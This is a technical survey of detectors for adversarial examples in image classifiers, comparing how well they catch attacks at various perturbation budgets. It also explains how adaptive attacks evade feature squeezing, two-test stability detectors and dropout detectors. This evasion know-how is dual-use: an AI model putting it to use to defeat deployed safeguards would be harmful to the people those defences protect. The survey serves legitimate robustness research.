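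Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View*, detected adversarial examples with features developed to find messages hidden in images. One set, called SPAM, takes the differences between neighbouring pixels and measures how often each difference follows each possible pair of preceding differences. In a clean image, a run of small differences usually continues, and added noise breaks it up. SPAM counts only differences from −3 to +3, which gives 7³ = 343 combinations. It computes these once for horizontal and vertical directions and once for diagonals, giving 686 features. A larger set, the Spatial Rich Model, predicts each pixel from its neighbours in 45 ways and derives 34,671 features from the errors.

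Liu and colleagues improved both sets by giving more weight to pixels that an attack would probably alter, which they estimated by running attacks themselves. This raised the share of CW-attacked images detected from 68% to 83% with SPAM, and from 91% to 93% with the larger set. The method works poorly on CIFAR-10 because its images have too few pixels for reliable statistics.

### Features inside the network

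*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a review by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), describes one explanation of adversarial examples, which is that attacks push an input off the "manifold" of natural images, the thin region these images occupy in the space of all possible pixel patterns. Density detectors look for this displacement in the network's internal features, where images of the same class tend to lie close together. A kernel density detector measures how near an input lies to the training images of its predicted class and flags it if few are close. A detector that uses local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from the input, which tends to be faster for a point off the manifold than for clean data.

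Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, compared the network's layers with one another. Using only clean images, they trained small networks to reconstruct the features of the middle layers from those of the last layer. The reconstruction gets worse when an attack changes a middle layer in a way that doesn't match the change in the last layer. The score, called Recovery Testing, is highest when the errors are large and occur in only a few layers. This fits their measurements of perturbations in 12 combinations of model and dataset. In 88% of attacked images, at least one layer amplified the change beyond a limit they had set using harmless alterations, compared with 4% of harmlessly altered images.

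### A second network

A defender can also train a second network to recognize attacked images, instead of choosing which property to check. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) trained an image classifier, froze it and made an attacked copy of every training image. They then attached a small detector network to one of the classifier's layers and trained the detector to tell the copies from the originals.

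On an equal mix of clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images, where guessing gives 50%, the detector was more than 80% accurate against every attack that reduced the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% accurate against those that reduced it below 10%. People could not see the changes these attacks made to the images. Metzen and colleagues suggested that the classifier's boundaries run close to the natural images and nearly parallel to them, so attacks keep pushing images in a few similar directions, which a network can learn. These results are for attackers who ignored the detector, and the same paper found that an attack adapted to the detector could fool it.

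### The same attack at a larger budget

Metzen and colleagues varied the L∞ budget from 1/255 to 4/255 and found that larger budgets generally lowered the classifier's accuracy and made the attack easier to detect. Liu and colleagues found the same on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives the share of attacked images caught by two of their detectors: SPAM and an older one that uses the network's internal activations. "Iterated" is essentially PGD without a random starting point.

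| Budget | SPAM, FGSM | SPAM, iterated | Activations, FGSM | Activations, iterated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 94.3% | 94.1% | 82.6% | 79.8% |
| 4/255 | 95.6% | 94.7% | 89.4% | 87.5% |
| 6/255 | 96.3% | 95.5% | 92.4% | 90.7% |
| 8/255 | 97.1% | 96.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% |

Detection rose with the budget in every column, although SPAM had little room to improve. SPAM also flagged fewer clean images at larger budgets. For FGSM, the share fell from 5.1% at 2/255 to 2.9% at 8/255.

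Lorenz and colleagues tested budgets small enough that the attack itself begins to fail. They used AutoAttack, a standard sequence of four attacks that includes two variants of PGD. The next table shows their results on CIFAR-10 for a Fourier detector that analysed feature maps. The false positive rates are estimates calculated from the miss rates and F1 scores (a measure that combines misses and false alarms), assuming equal numbers of clean and attacked images. The last column is the success rate multiplied by the miss rate.

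| Budget | Attack success rate, no detector | Attacks missed | False positive rate (estimated) | Attacks that succeed and pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 7% | 11% | 7% |
| 2/255 | 94% | 14% | 20% | 13% |
| 1/255 | 56% | 30% | 31% | 17% |
| 0.5/255 | 23% | 41% | 43% | 9% |

The attacker did best with a budget of 1/255, even though the attack then failed almost half the time against the classifier alone. But the detector flagged a fifth or more of clean images, so a defender could hardly use it. With a threshold that flagged fewer clean images, the detector would miss many more of the attacks at 2/255, which nearly always fool the classifier, and the attacker's best budget might well be larger.

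ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 × 64 pixels showed no such peak. AutoAttack still succeeded 98% of the time at 0.5/255, so a smaller budget barely reduced its success, and the share of attempts that both succeeded and passed the detector rose from 0% at 8/255 to 36% at 0.5/255. Image size was not the only cause, because the attack also succeeded 93% of the time at 0.5/255 on ImageNet pictures of 32 × 32 pixels, the size used in CIFAR-10. A classifier that has to separate 1,000 classes probably has decision boundaries closer to each image.

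Lorenz and colleagues concluded that 8/255, the usual budget for ranking robust models on the public leaderboard RobustBench, is unrealistically large. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people also spotted more than half of the altered images from 4/255 upwards, and more than 80% at 8/255.

Recent detectors show the same trend. Yun and colleagues varied the budget of four attacks from 0.01 to 0.1 (about 2.5/255 to 25/255). As the budget grew, Recovery Testing generally improved, but their stability test often got worse. *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations* (2026) studies a model that locates objects in photographs and encodes its outputs with an error-correcting code. For three of the attacks, the detector's AUC rose with the budget and reached 1 at ε = 4. The model's performance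 was already close to zero at that budget, so a larger one would not have helped the attacker. At ε ≤ 2, the detector did little better than guessing on ordinary disturbances, which did not harm the model. Attacks at these budgets did substantial harm.

### Training on large changes and testing on small ones

A trained detector's performance also depends on the size of the perturbations in its training data. Metzen and colleagues found that detectors trained on small perturbations worked reasonably well on large ones, but detectors trained on large perturbations did poorly on small ones.

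The choice of threshold can produce this asymmetry by itself. Suppose a detector's score has a standard deviation of 1 and averages 0 for clean images, 1 for small attacks and 4 for large ones. Training on clean images and large attacks puts the threshold at 2, halfway between their averages. The detector then catches 98% of large attacks but only 16% of small ones, and it flags 2% of clean images. Training on clean images and small attacks puts the threshold at 0.5. The detector then catches 69% of small attacks and nearly all large ones, but it flags 31% of clean images.

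In this example the defender can fix the problem by lowering the threshold, though this causes more false alarms. No threshold helps if the detector has learned to rely on a conspicuous sign that small attacks don't leave. Metzen and colleagues reported accuracy at a fixed threshold, so their results don't show which problem occurred. One of their ImageNet results suggests that large and small attacks can leave the same signs. A detector trained on an iterated attack with an L2 budget of 400 (with pixel values from 0 to 255) did no better than guessing against that attack. A detector trained at a budget of 1,200 was 78% accurate against the attack with a budget of 400. The smaller attack was therefore detectable, even though training on it had not produced a working detector.

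Detectors also transferred unevenly between kinds of attack. In the ImageNet test, a detector trained on FGSM was 61% accurate against one version of DeepFool, an attack that moves an image just across the nearest class boundary. A detector trained on another version of DeepFool was 81% to 91% accurate against each of the five attacks.

Newer detectors transfer better between attacks. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) describes a detector that was trained on FGSM alone and averaged 99.8% accuracy against other gradient-based attacks, though training on some other attacks gave weaker results. *Detecting Adversarial Data via Perturbation Forgery* (2024) proposes training on artificial noise instead. The method starts from the noise of a common attack such as FGSM and repeatedly varies its statistics, so that the detector learns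 a family of patterns. Neither result shows whether a detector trained at one perturbation budget will work at a much smaller one.

### A better attack at the same budget

In Liu and colleagues' results, the iterated attack was harder to detect than FGSM at every budget, but only by 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points. Raising the budget from 2/255 to 8/255 changed detectability by up to 13.5 points.

The performance of other detectors varies more between attacks of equal size. Wang (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Data*, compared nine attacks of size 4/255 on ImageNet photographs. The AUC of the LID detector ranged from 0.875 to 0.978, while that of a detector trained on artificial noise stayed between 0.986 and 0.994. Much of the advantage an attacker gained by switching attacks therefore came from weaknesses of the LID detector.

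DeepFool and CW complicate the comparison because they search for the smallest change that fools the classifier, so their changes are usually both better optimised and smaller. Both fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier every time in tests by Lorenz and colleagues. The Fourier detector caught 54% of the DeepFool images and 53% of the CW images while flagging an estimated 45% of clean ones, which is close to guessing. Yet Recovery Testing had an AUC of 0.999 against CW on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.969 against PGD. It also reached 0.9999 against AutoAttack, so stronger attacks were not necessarily harder to detect in those tests. The two detectors probably respond to different effects of an attack. Nothing in CW's objective keeps the network's layers consistent with one another unless the attacker adds a term for it.

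## Detectors that test how stable a prediction is

DeepFool and CW make minimal changes that leave little trace in an image, but the altered image ends up only just inside the wrong class, where a slight further alteration can undo the attack. Stability tests exploit this weakness. A stronger attack can often pass them by pushing the image further into the wrong class, so it can be harder to detect than a weaker one, which is the reverse of the usual relation.

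### Why a minimal attack is unstable

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one or more for each class, with decision boundaries between them. The CW attack with κ = 0 moves an image just across the target class's boundary.

Suppose the boundary near an image is flat, and random noise with standard deviation σ changes every colour value. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can move the image across it, and that part also has standard deviation σ. An image at L2 distance d from the boundary then crosses it with probability Φ(−d/σ). With σ = 0.1, the probability is 46% at a distance of 0.01, 16% at 0.1 and 0.1% at 0.3. An image that has barely crossed the boundary therefore returns to its original class almost half the time.

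Clean photographs also lie close to a boundary, but not that close. In *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017), CW changed ImageNet photographs by an average of 0.67 in L2 to move them into a chosen wrong class. These photographs had 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 colour values, so noise with σ = 0.1 has an L2 norm of about 39, nearly 60 times the size of the attack. Such noise would still almost never carry an image across a flat boundary 0.67 away, because it spreads over all directions, while the attack moves the image straight toward the boundary. Real boundaries curve, so these probabilities are only illustrative.

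### Feature squeezing

Xu and colleagues built a detector on this difference between clean and attacked images. It simplifies, or "squeezes", an image and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. They used three kinds of squeezer:

- Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value to one of a few levels. With one bit, every value below 0.5 becomes 0 and every value above it becomes 1.
- Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window, so an isolated bright pixel disappears.
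- Non-local smoothing replaces each small patch with an average of similar patches from elsewhere in the image.

The classifier then gives one list of class probabilities for the original image and another for the squeezed one. The detector's score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists, which ranges from 0 to 2. For example, suppose an attacked picture of a cat gets probabilities of 0.05 for cat, 0.90 for dog and 0.05 for bird. After squeezing, the probabilities are 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, so the score is 0.80 + 0.80 + 0 = 1.6. The probabilities for a clean picture might change from 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 to 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, which gives a score of 0.10.

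A defender doesn't know which attack to expect, so the joint detector applies several squeezers and keeps the highest score. Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only clean images, so that no more than 5% of them exceeded it. The threshold was 0.0029 for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, but 1.14 for CIFAR-10 and 1.21 for ImageNet. The digits are already nearly black and white, and squeezing hardly changes the classifier's predictions for them.

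The joint detectors caught 98% of successful attacks on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet, with false positive rates of 4%, 5% and 8%. These figures cover up to eleven attacks by an attacker unaware of the detector. They probably overstate the detectors' performance a little, because Xu and colleagues chose the combination of squeezers that did best against those same attacks.

Detection varied widely between attacks. The table gives results on CIFAR-10. CW has versions for different norms, and the CW rows cover attacks that aim for a particular wrong class.

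| Attack | Mean L∞ change | Mean L2 change | Share detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.016 | 0.86 | 21% |
| Iterated FGSM | 0.008 | 0.37 | 55% |
| DeepFool | 0.028 | 0.24 | 77% |
| CW, L2 version | 0.034 | 0.29 | 100% |
| CW, L∞ version | 0.012 | 0.45 | 98% |
| CW, L0 version | 0.650 | 2.10 | 98% |

FGSM, the crudest of these attacks, was the hardest to detect. Its iterated version escaped detection 45% of the time, compared with 2% for the L∞ version of CW, even though it made smaller changes by both measures. That doesn't fit the explanation Xu and colleagues suspected, which was that FGSM and its iterated version escaped because they make larger changes and the squeezers suit small ones. Part of the explanation may be how far each attack goes into the wrong class. The iterated attack keeps raising the loss after crossing the boundary, and it can go into whichever wrong class is easiest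 to reach. CW has to reach one particular class and is designed to keep its change small.

DeepFool may have escaped detection for a different reason. Its images had an average confidence of only 73%, compared with 98% for the L2 version of CW. When the original prediction is less confident, squeezing can shift less probability away from the predicted class, so the score may stay below 1.14 even if the predicted class changes.

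### Raising the confidence margin

The confidence margin κ controls how far an attack pushes an image into the wrong class. Suppose a classifier has only two classes, and squeezing an attacked image always lowers the wrong class's lead over the correct one by 15. With κ = 10, the lead falls from 10 to −5, so the prediction reverses and the detector's score is 1.99. With κ = 20, the lead falls to 5, so the wrong class still has a probability of 99.3% and the score is only 0.013. That would be low enough to evade detection at the CIFAR-10 threshold but not at the much lower MNIST one. With κ = 40, the lead falls to 25, and the score is close enough to zero to evade detection at both. In practice, a larger change may also lose more of its lead under squeezing, but raising κ still helps the attack as long as that loss grows more slowly than κ.

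Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, tested this on 100 MNIST images and 100 CIFAR-10 images. They raised κ in CW above the 10 that Xu and colleagues had used, without designing an attack around the squeezers. They also tested EAD, a generalisation of CW that penalises the L1 norm of the change as well as the L2 norm. The table shows results for untargeted attacks, where any wrong class counts. An attack succeeds only if it fools the classifier and passes the joint detector.

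| Dataset | κ | CW success | CW mean L2 change | EAD success | EAD mean L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0% | 1.96 | 24% | 2.29 |
| MNIST | 20 | 15% | 2.47 | 80% | 2.77 |
| MNIST | 30 | 64% | 3.02 | 95% | 3.26 |
| MNIST | 40 | 87% | 3.59 | 97% | 3.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32% | 0.27 | 46% | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 78% | 0.71 | 78% | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 96% | 1.42 | 94% | 1.55 |
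| CIFAR-10 | 70 | 100% | 2.83 | 100% | 2.67 |

Success rose with κ for both attacks on both datasets. Targeted attacks needed more strength on CIFAR-10, where CW aimed at the least likely class succeeded 6% of the time at κ = 30 and 94% at κ = 50. On MNIST, the same targeted attack succeeded more often than the untargeted one at κ = 30 (91% against 64%). Untargeted EAD also succeeded more often than untargeted CW on MNIST (80% against 64%), and with a smaller average change (2.77 against 3.02).

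A higher κ required a larger change to the image. On CIFAR-10, the L2 norm of CW's change grew about tenfold between κ = 10 and κ = 70. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 colour values, the change would grow from about 1/255 to 13/255 per value. The stronger attack should be much easier to catch with a detector that measures gradient energy, since the energy of the noise would grow about a hundredfold if its pattern stayed the same.

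Sharma and Chen described the visual distortion from EAD at high κ as minimal, but their only evidence was a small random selection of images. In the perception study that tested several budgets, people spotted more than 80% of images altered at 8/255, though those were different images. On MNIST, iterated FGSM reached its best result only when it changed some pixels by 0.9 of the full brightness range, which Sharma and Chen acknowledged was clearly visible.

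Raising the perturbation budget has a similar effect to raising κ. In *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) tested feature squeezing on ImageNet at a false positive rate of 5%, against attackers unaware of the detector. When the L∞ budget rose from 0.03 (about 8/255) to 0.1 (about 26/255), the share of PGD attacks caught fell from 67% to 57%. For an attack that used CW's loss within the same budgets, the share fell from 30% to 1.4%, which is lower than the rate at which the detector flagged clean images.

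An attacker who knows about the squeezers can include them in the search for an adversarial example, but this also requires large changes to the input. Xu and colleagues tried such an attack, designed by other researchers, on their MNIST detector. With no limit on the size of the change, the attack succeeded 68% of the time when untargeted and 24% when targeting the least likely class. With an L∞ budget of 0.3, the usual limit for MNIST, those rates fell to 1% and 0%.

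### Two tests that pull in opposite directions

Feature squeezing fails to detect adversarial images that lie deep inside the wrong class. Yu and colleagues proposed a detector to catch those images as well, which rejects an input if its prediction is too unstable or too stable.

The noise test adds random noise to the input and rejects the input if the class probabilities change by a large amount, measured with the same sum of differences as feature squeezing. The distance test runs an attack on the input and counts the steps needed to change its predicted class. It rejects the input if the count is high, which suggests that the input lies far from any decision boundary. One version of this test counts the steps to a chosen class, and another counts the steps to any other class.

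Clean photographs tend to pass both tests because they resist random noise but are close to a decision boundary in some direction. A minimal attack should fail the noise test. An attacker who knows about that test can search for an image that keeps its wrong class under noise, but this moves the image farther from the boundary and makes it more likely to fail the distance test.

Yu and colleagues observed this during an attack on ImageNet photographs. After about 100 steps, the attacked images began to change as little under noise as clean ones. At almost the same point, they began to need more steps than clean images to change class. After 400 steps, the middle ranges of the two groups hardly overlapped.

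They then tested an attacker who knew the whole detector and tried to pass both tests while fooling the classifier. The L∞ budget was 0.1, which often distorted the images noticeably. The table gives the share of attacked images each test rejected when its threshold produced a 20% false positive rate. The learning rate sets the size of the attacker's steps. The distance test shown is the version that aims at a chosen class.

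| Attacker's loss | Learning rate | Noise test | Distance test | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 49.4% |
| PGD | 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 61.2% |
| CW | 0.01 | 68.2% | 43.6% | 68.8% |
| CW | 0.03 | 10.3% | 80.0% | 71.8% |
| CW | 0.1 | 6.8% | 88.2% | 80.9% |

As the learning rate rose, the attacks got better at passing the noise test and worse at passing the distance test. The combined detector caught at least 49% of the attacks in every case. It sometimes did worse than one of its tests used alone because it needed stricter thresholds to keep the overall false positive rate at 20%. Against an attacker who knew about it, feature squeezing caught less than 1% at the same false positive rate.

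Even so, half of the attacked images evaded the detector in the worst case, while it rejected one clean image in five. When Yu and colleagues lowered the false positive rate to 10%, worst-case detection fell to 26%. The detector also took about five seconds to check a clean photograph, and it spent most of that time searching for a route to any other class.

Performance was worse on CIFAR-10, with 37% worst-case detection at a 20% false positive rate. The paper attributes this to the classifier, which tolerated only a tenth as much noise as the one for ImageNet, and to the smaller images, which probably lay farther from the decision boundary. As a result, clean CIFAR-10 images did not fit either test well.

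A larger budget helped the attacker against this detector too. At a 20% false positive rate, worst-case detection on ImageNet fell from 57% with a budget of 0.03 to 49% with a budget of 0.1. A larger budget leaves more room to satisfy the tests while also fooling the classifier.

### How attacked images passed both tests

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined thirteen published defences, including the two-test detector, and found attacks that overcame or substantially weakened all of them. They noted that the detector relies on there being no attacked image that both keeps its class under noise and lies close to a boundary. The original experiments did not establish this, since the search used in them got about half of the attacked images past the detector in the worst case.

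That search had to lower four quantities at once: one for fooling the classifier, one for the noise test and two for the distance test. Only one of the four had an adjustable weight, and Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the other three hardly influenced the result.

Tramèr and colleagues also found that the program's version of PGD left out the sign operation, which normally gives each step a fixed size. When a classifier is very confident, the gradient of its loss can be 0.00001 or smaller, so the attack barely moves. The detector counted steps with the same version of PGD, so a high count could mean that the classifier was confident, even if the boundary was close. Yu and colleagues told them that the omission was deliberate. Tramèr and colleagues thought the detector would probably have worked better with the standard version.

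Their own attack first produced an image far inside the wrong class, which would pass the noise test, and then searched between that image and the original for a point that would pass both tests. Such a point often existed, though sometimes in a range so narrow that a search of 1,000 evenly spaced candidates missed it.

The flat-boundary example shows why an attacked image can pass both tests. Suppose the noise test accepts images at least 0.3 from the boundary and the distance test accepts those within 1.0. An attacked image 0.01 past the boundary fails the noise test, and one 3 past it fails the distance test, but one 0.6 past it passes both. Moving deeper improves stability and reduces closeness, as Yu and colleagues found. But the detector has to accept a range of distances to let clean images through, and an attacked image can fall in the same range. The defender can narrow the range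 only by rejecting more clean images.

Against such a detector, the best attack has moderate strength. CW usually stops too close to the boundary, while PGD raises the classifier's confidence to abnormal levels. Tramèr and colleagues showed the same with another detector, which compares the scores an image receives with and without noise. Its designers reported that it caught 71% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for attacked images whose raw scores matched those of a clean image from another class, so that the classifier's confidence was neither too low nor too high. The basic version of the detector caught 17% of these. When they also matched the scores under noise, it caught none, and every image still fooled the classifier.

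### Lipschitz-margin detection

More recently, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, October 2026) described detectors based on the margin, which is the top class's lead over its closest rival. If a classifier's scores cannot change quickly as its input changes, a small perturbation cannot give the wrong class a large margin.

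The Lipschitz constant L limits the speed of that change. When an input moves by an L2 distance of ε, the list of scores moves by at most Lε, so the difference between any two scores changes by at most √2·L·ε. A successful attack has to remove the correct class's lead, q(x), and then build up a lead for the wrong class, q(x̂). Both must fit within the limit:

q(x) + q(x̂) ≤ √2 · L · ε

The defender doesn't know q(x) but knows it cannot be negative, so the detector can flag every input whose lead is at most √2·L·ε. With L = 1 and a budget of ε = 0.3, the threshold is 0.42. The detector is guaranteed to flag every successful attack within the budget, whichever algorithm produced it and whatever the attacker knows. It also flags any clean image whose lead is at or below the threshold. A larger declared budget raises the threshold and so increases the number of false alarms.

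Zhang and colleagues distinguish three levels of protection:

- Full certification requires a known value of L that holds for all inputs. Some specially designed networks have one, such as SortNet, for which L = 1.
- Conditional certification applies to ordinary networks, where any provable value of L is too large to be useful. The detector estimates L near each input, and the guarantee covers only those attacks for which the estimate is high enough.
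- Empirical protection describes attacks that the detector caught in experiments without a guarantee.

For ordinary networks, the simpler of the two detectors runs a short attack on each input, within the declared budget, and uses the result to estimate L. Most of the terms in the formula cancel with this estimate, so the detector flags an input exactly when this attack changes the predicted class. This works because every successful attack within the budget is within that same distance of its original image, which the classifier assigns to another class. The other detector also finds a nearby point where the lead is larger and uses it to refine the estimate.

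This reverses the distance test of Yu and colleagues, which rejects inputs whose class is hard to change. Both tests can be reasonable because they consider changes of very different sizes. Yu and colleagues searched within an L∞ distance of 0.03, which allows an L2 change of up to about 12 on an ImageNet photograph, and most clean photographs change class within that range. Zhang and colleagues tested L2 changes of 1 or less on ImageNet, and many clean photographs keep their class under changes that small.

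The table shows the share of clean images flagged at each L2 budget. The SortNet column is for the fully certified detector, which catches all attacks within the budget. The other columns are for the refined detector on standard image classifiers (VGG16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16), where it caught at least 99% of the attacks in the main tests.

| L2 budget | SortNet, CIFAR-10 | VGG16, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, ImageNet |
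|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5% | 29.9% | 9.4% | 3.6% |
| 0.3 | 31.5% | 75.8% | 23.7% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 58.5% | 93.6% | 32.8% | 15.4% |
| 1.0 | 95.0% | 99.7% | 53.5% | 26.6% |

The detector can be practical at small budgets, especially with ViT-B/16. At a budget of 0.1, it caught every attack on that network with a false positive rate of 3.6%, while a competing detector without guarantees caught 89.5% with a false positive rate of 11.2%. But on CIFAR-10, the VGG16 version rejected nearly every clean image at a budget of 0.5, which corresponds to a change of about 2/255 per colour value. Zhang and colleagues cut this false positive rate to 32.2% by training the classifier on adversarial examples, which increases the predicted class's lead on clean images. Detection stayed above 99%.

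On the two ImageNet networks, the conditional guarantee covered 63% to 80% of successful attacks. Defenders can measure this share in experiments, but they cannot tell whether the guarantee covers a particular attack after deployment. Checking requires the original image, which a deployed detector does not have.

The covered share also depends on the attack. When Zhang and colleagues used an attack designed to give the wrong class the largest possible lead, the refined detector's covered share on ImageNet fell to between 12% and 33%. A more thorough estimate of L restored it to at least 92%, but required more computation and caused some extra false alarms. Even with the basic estimate, fewer than 1% of attempts both fooled the ImageNet classifier and escaped the refined detector, compared with at most 2.8% for the simpler detector. On CIFAR-10, none escaped either detector. An attack escapes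 the simpler detector when the defender's short search fails to reach another class.

All these results apply only to attackers who stay within the declared budget. Zhang and colleagues make no claim about larger changes and acknowledge that their detectors miss some attacks when the attacker's budget is large. For example, suppose L = 1, the declared budget is 0.3 and a clean image has a lead of 0.3. An attack within the budget can give the wrong class a lead of at most 0.12, well below the threshold of 0.42. With a change of 0.6, that limit rises to 0.55, so the attack may pass. Sharma and Chen's CW images would be far outside most of the budgets in the table. At κ = 70, their average change on CIFAR-10 was 2.83, while the fully certified detector already flagged 95% of clean images at a budget of 1.

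## What a detector costs an attacker who knows about it

Zhang and colleagues' guarantee holds only up to the declared budget, so an attacker has to make a larger change to escape it. Most detectors have no guarantee, and researchers have to measure how much harder the detector makes an attack. They run an adaptive attack and compare the size of its changes, or its success rate, with the figures for the same classifier without a detector.

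### Ten detectors, tested again

Carlini and Wagner made this comparison in 2017 for ten detectors from seven papers. They used the L2 version of the CW attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10, always targeting a specific wrong class.

One detector is a digit classifier retrained with an eleventh class for attacked images. It caught 98.5% of MNIST attacks when the attacker was unaware of it. Once the attacker knew about it, the CW attack succeeded every time, and the mean L2 change rose only 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017), which proposed it, had reported that the detector either caught attacks with more than 80% accuracy or made the attacker's changes over 150% larger. Its experiments relied on weaker attacks such as FGSM.

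A second detector was a separate network, so the attacker had to fool two networks at once. Carlini and Wagner joined them into one function. It keeps the classifier's score for each class and adds one more score, for "attacked":

(detector's score + 1) × highest class score

The detector's score is positive when it flags an image. If the highest class score is 8 and the detector's score is 0.5, the extra score is 12 and "attacked" wins. With a detector score of −0.5, the extra score is 4 and the ordinary class wins. CW can treat the whole system as a single classifier and search for the smallest change that makes the target class win. This attack succeeded every time, with a mean change of 2.31. On CIFAR-10, attacks on these two detectors needed changes less than 5% larger than attacks on the classifier alone.

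The table shows the detectors for which the paper gives comparable figures.

| Detector | Data | Unaware CW attacks caught | Mean L2 change, no detector | Mean L2 change, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network | MNIST | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network on internal layers | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Blurring | MNIST | 80% | 2.05 | no increase |
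| Kernel density | MNIST | no figure | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Dropout | MNIST | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Dropout | CIFAR-10 | 95% | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

The network on internal layers is by Metzen and colleagues, and its 81% came with a 28% false positive rate. The 80% for blurring is the share of attacked images that the classifier no longer misclassified afterward.

Three more detectors used principal component analysis, which describes an image as a mixture of patterns, ordered by how much the training images vary along each. The first looked for unusual amounts of the last patterns, which are common in attacked digits. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the borders of MNIST images, which are almost always black until an attack alters them. They evaded the detector by leaving the last patterns unchanged, and on CIFAR-10 they found no difference to detect. The second, which analysed the network's internal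 features, flagged more than 90% of clean images as attacked. The third gave the classifier only the first 25 patterns. This nearly tripled the change an attacker needed, but an undefended convolutional network was still harder to fool.

Of the ten detectors, five did not improve robustness, three improved it slightly, and two helped only on simple data. Percentage increases can make a detector look more effective than it is. The 34% increase for the network on internal layers takes the change from about 0.8/255 to 1.0/255 per colour value if it is spread evenly over the image, which nobody would see. Dropout on CIFAR-10 forced a fivefold increase, to about 5/255. Carlini and Wagner called the result imperceptible, but they judged this from sample images and did not test it on people.

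### An attack that failed at first

The detector uses dropout to make 30 versions of the network, each with random parts switched off, and flags an image if their predictions vary too much. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with a joint function like the one above. The detector still caught 60% of the attacked images, so it would have seemed fairly strong if they had stopped there.

They found that the attack was flawed. The detector computes its score from class probabilities, which can differ by several orders of magnitude, so no constant c could balance the size of the change against the rest of the objective. They changed the objective to fool many fixed versions of the network at once. If every version gives the same wrong answer, the predictions don't vary. The revised attack succeeded 98% of the time.

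Dropout was the only one of the ten detectors that they did not consider completely broken. An attacker who can't predict which parts of the network will be switched off is in much the same position as one who can't see the network at all, and has to make an image that would fool a family of networks.

Yun and colleagues measured how much fooling the classifier conflicts with evading the detector. For 1,000 images that PGD had altered successfully, they compared the direction that best fools the classifier with the direction that best lowers the Recovery Testing score. The two directions opposed each other in 99.8% of cases, with a median cosine of −0.76 (−1 would be exactly opposite). The attacker therefore has to give up some progress on one goal to gain on the other at each step, but can still reach an image that satisfies both. When Yun and colleagues combined Recovery Testing with their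 stability test and attacked the combination at a budget of 8/255, the strongest attack fooled the classifier and passed the detector for 79% of images, at a false positive rate of 5%.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

By 2020, researchers had broken many detectors one at a time, including the pair of opposing tests. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) showed how to judge claims about a detector without attacking it. He proved that anyone with a good enough detector could also build a robust classifier, which is known to be hard.

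Here "detector" means the whole system, which either labels an image or rejects it. The detector is robust on a clean image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects. If a detector is robust in this sense on 90% of images at distance 8/255, the theorem implies that there is a classifier, with no option to reject, that labels at least 90% of images correctly under any attack of up to 4/255.

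Given an image x̂, which an attacker may have altered, the classifier first runs the detector on it. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier returns the detector's label. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label. If there is none, it guesses.

To see why this works, take a clean image x on which the detector is robust, and an attacked version x̂ within ε/2 of it. The search cannot come up empty, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other accepted image x′ first, but that does no harm:

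d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

So x′ is within ε of x, and every label the detector gives within that distance is correct. In the same way, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The proof doesn't depend on how the detector works. It requires only a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, which gives the first step in the line above. All Lp norms with p ≥ 1 qualify. The theorem doesn't cover adversarial patches, because their usual measure, the number of adjacent altered pixels, violates the triangle inequality.

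For a neural network, there is no known quick way to find an accepted image nearby or to show that none exists, so the classifier's search could take impossibly long. However, the classifier needs no more training data than the detector did.

Tramèr also proved the reverse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled image within ε/2 of it. Zhang and colleagues' simpler detector runs a practical version of this search over the full budget. Together the two theorems mean that, computing time aside, the option to reject lets a defender withstand changes at most twice as large.

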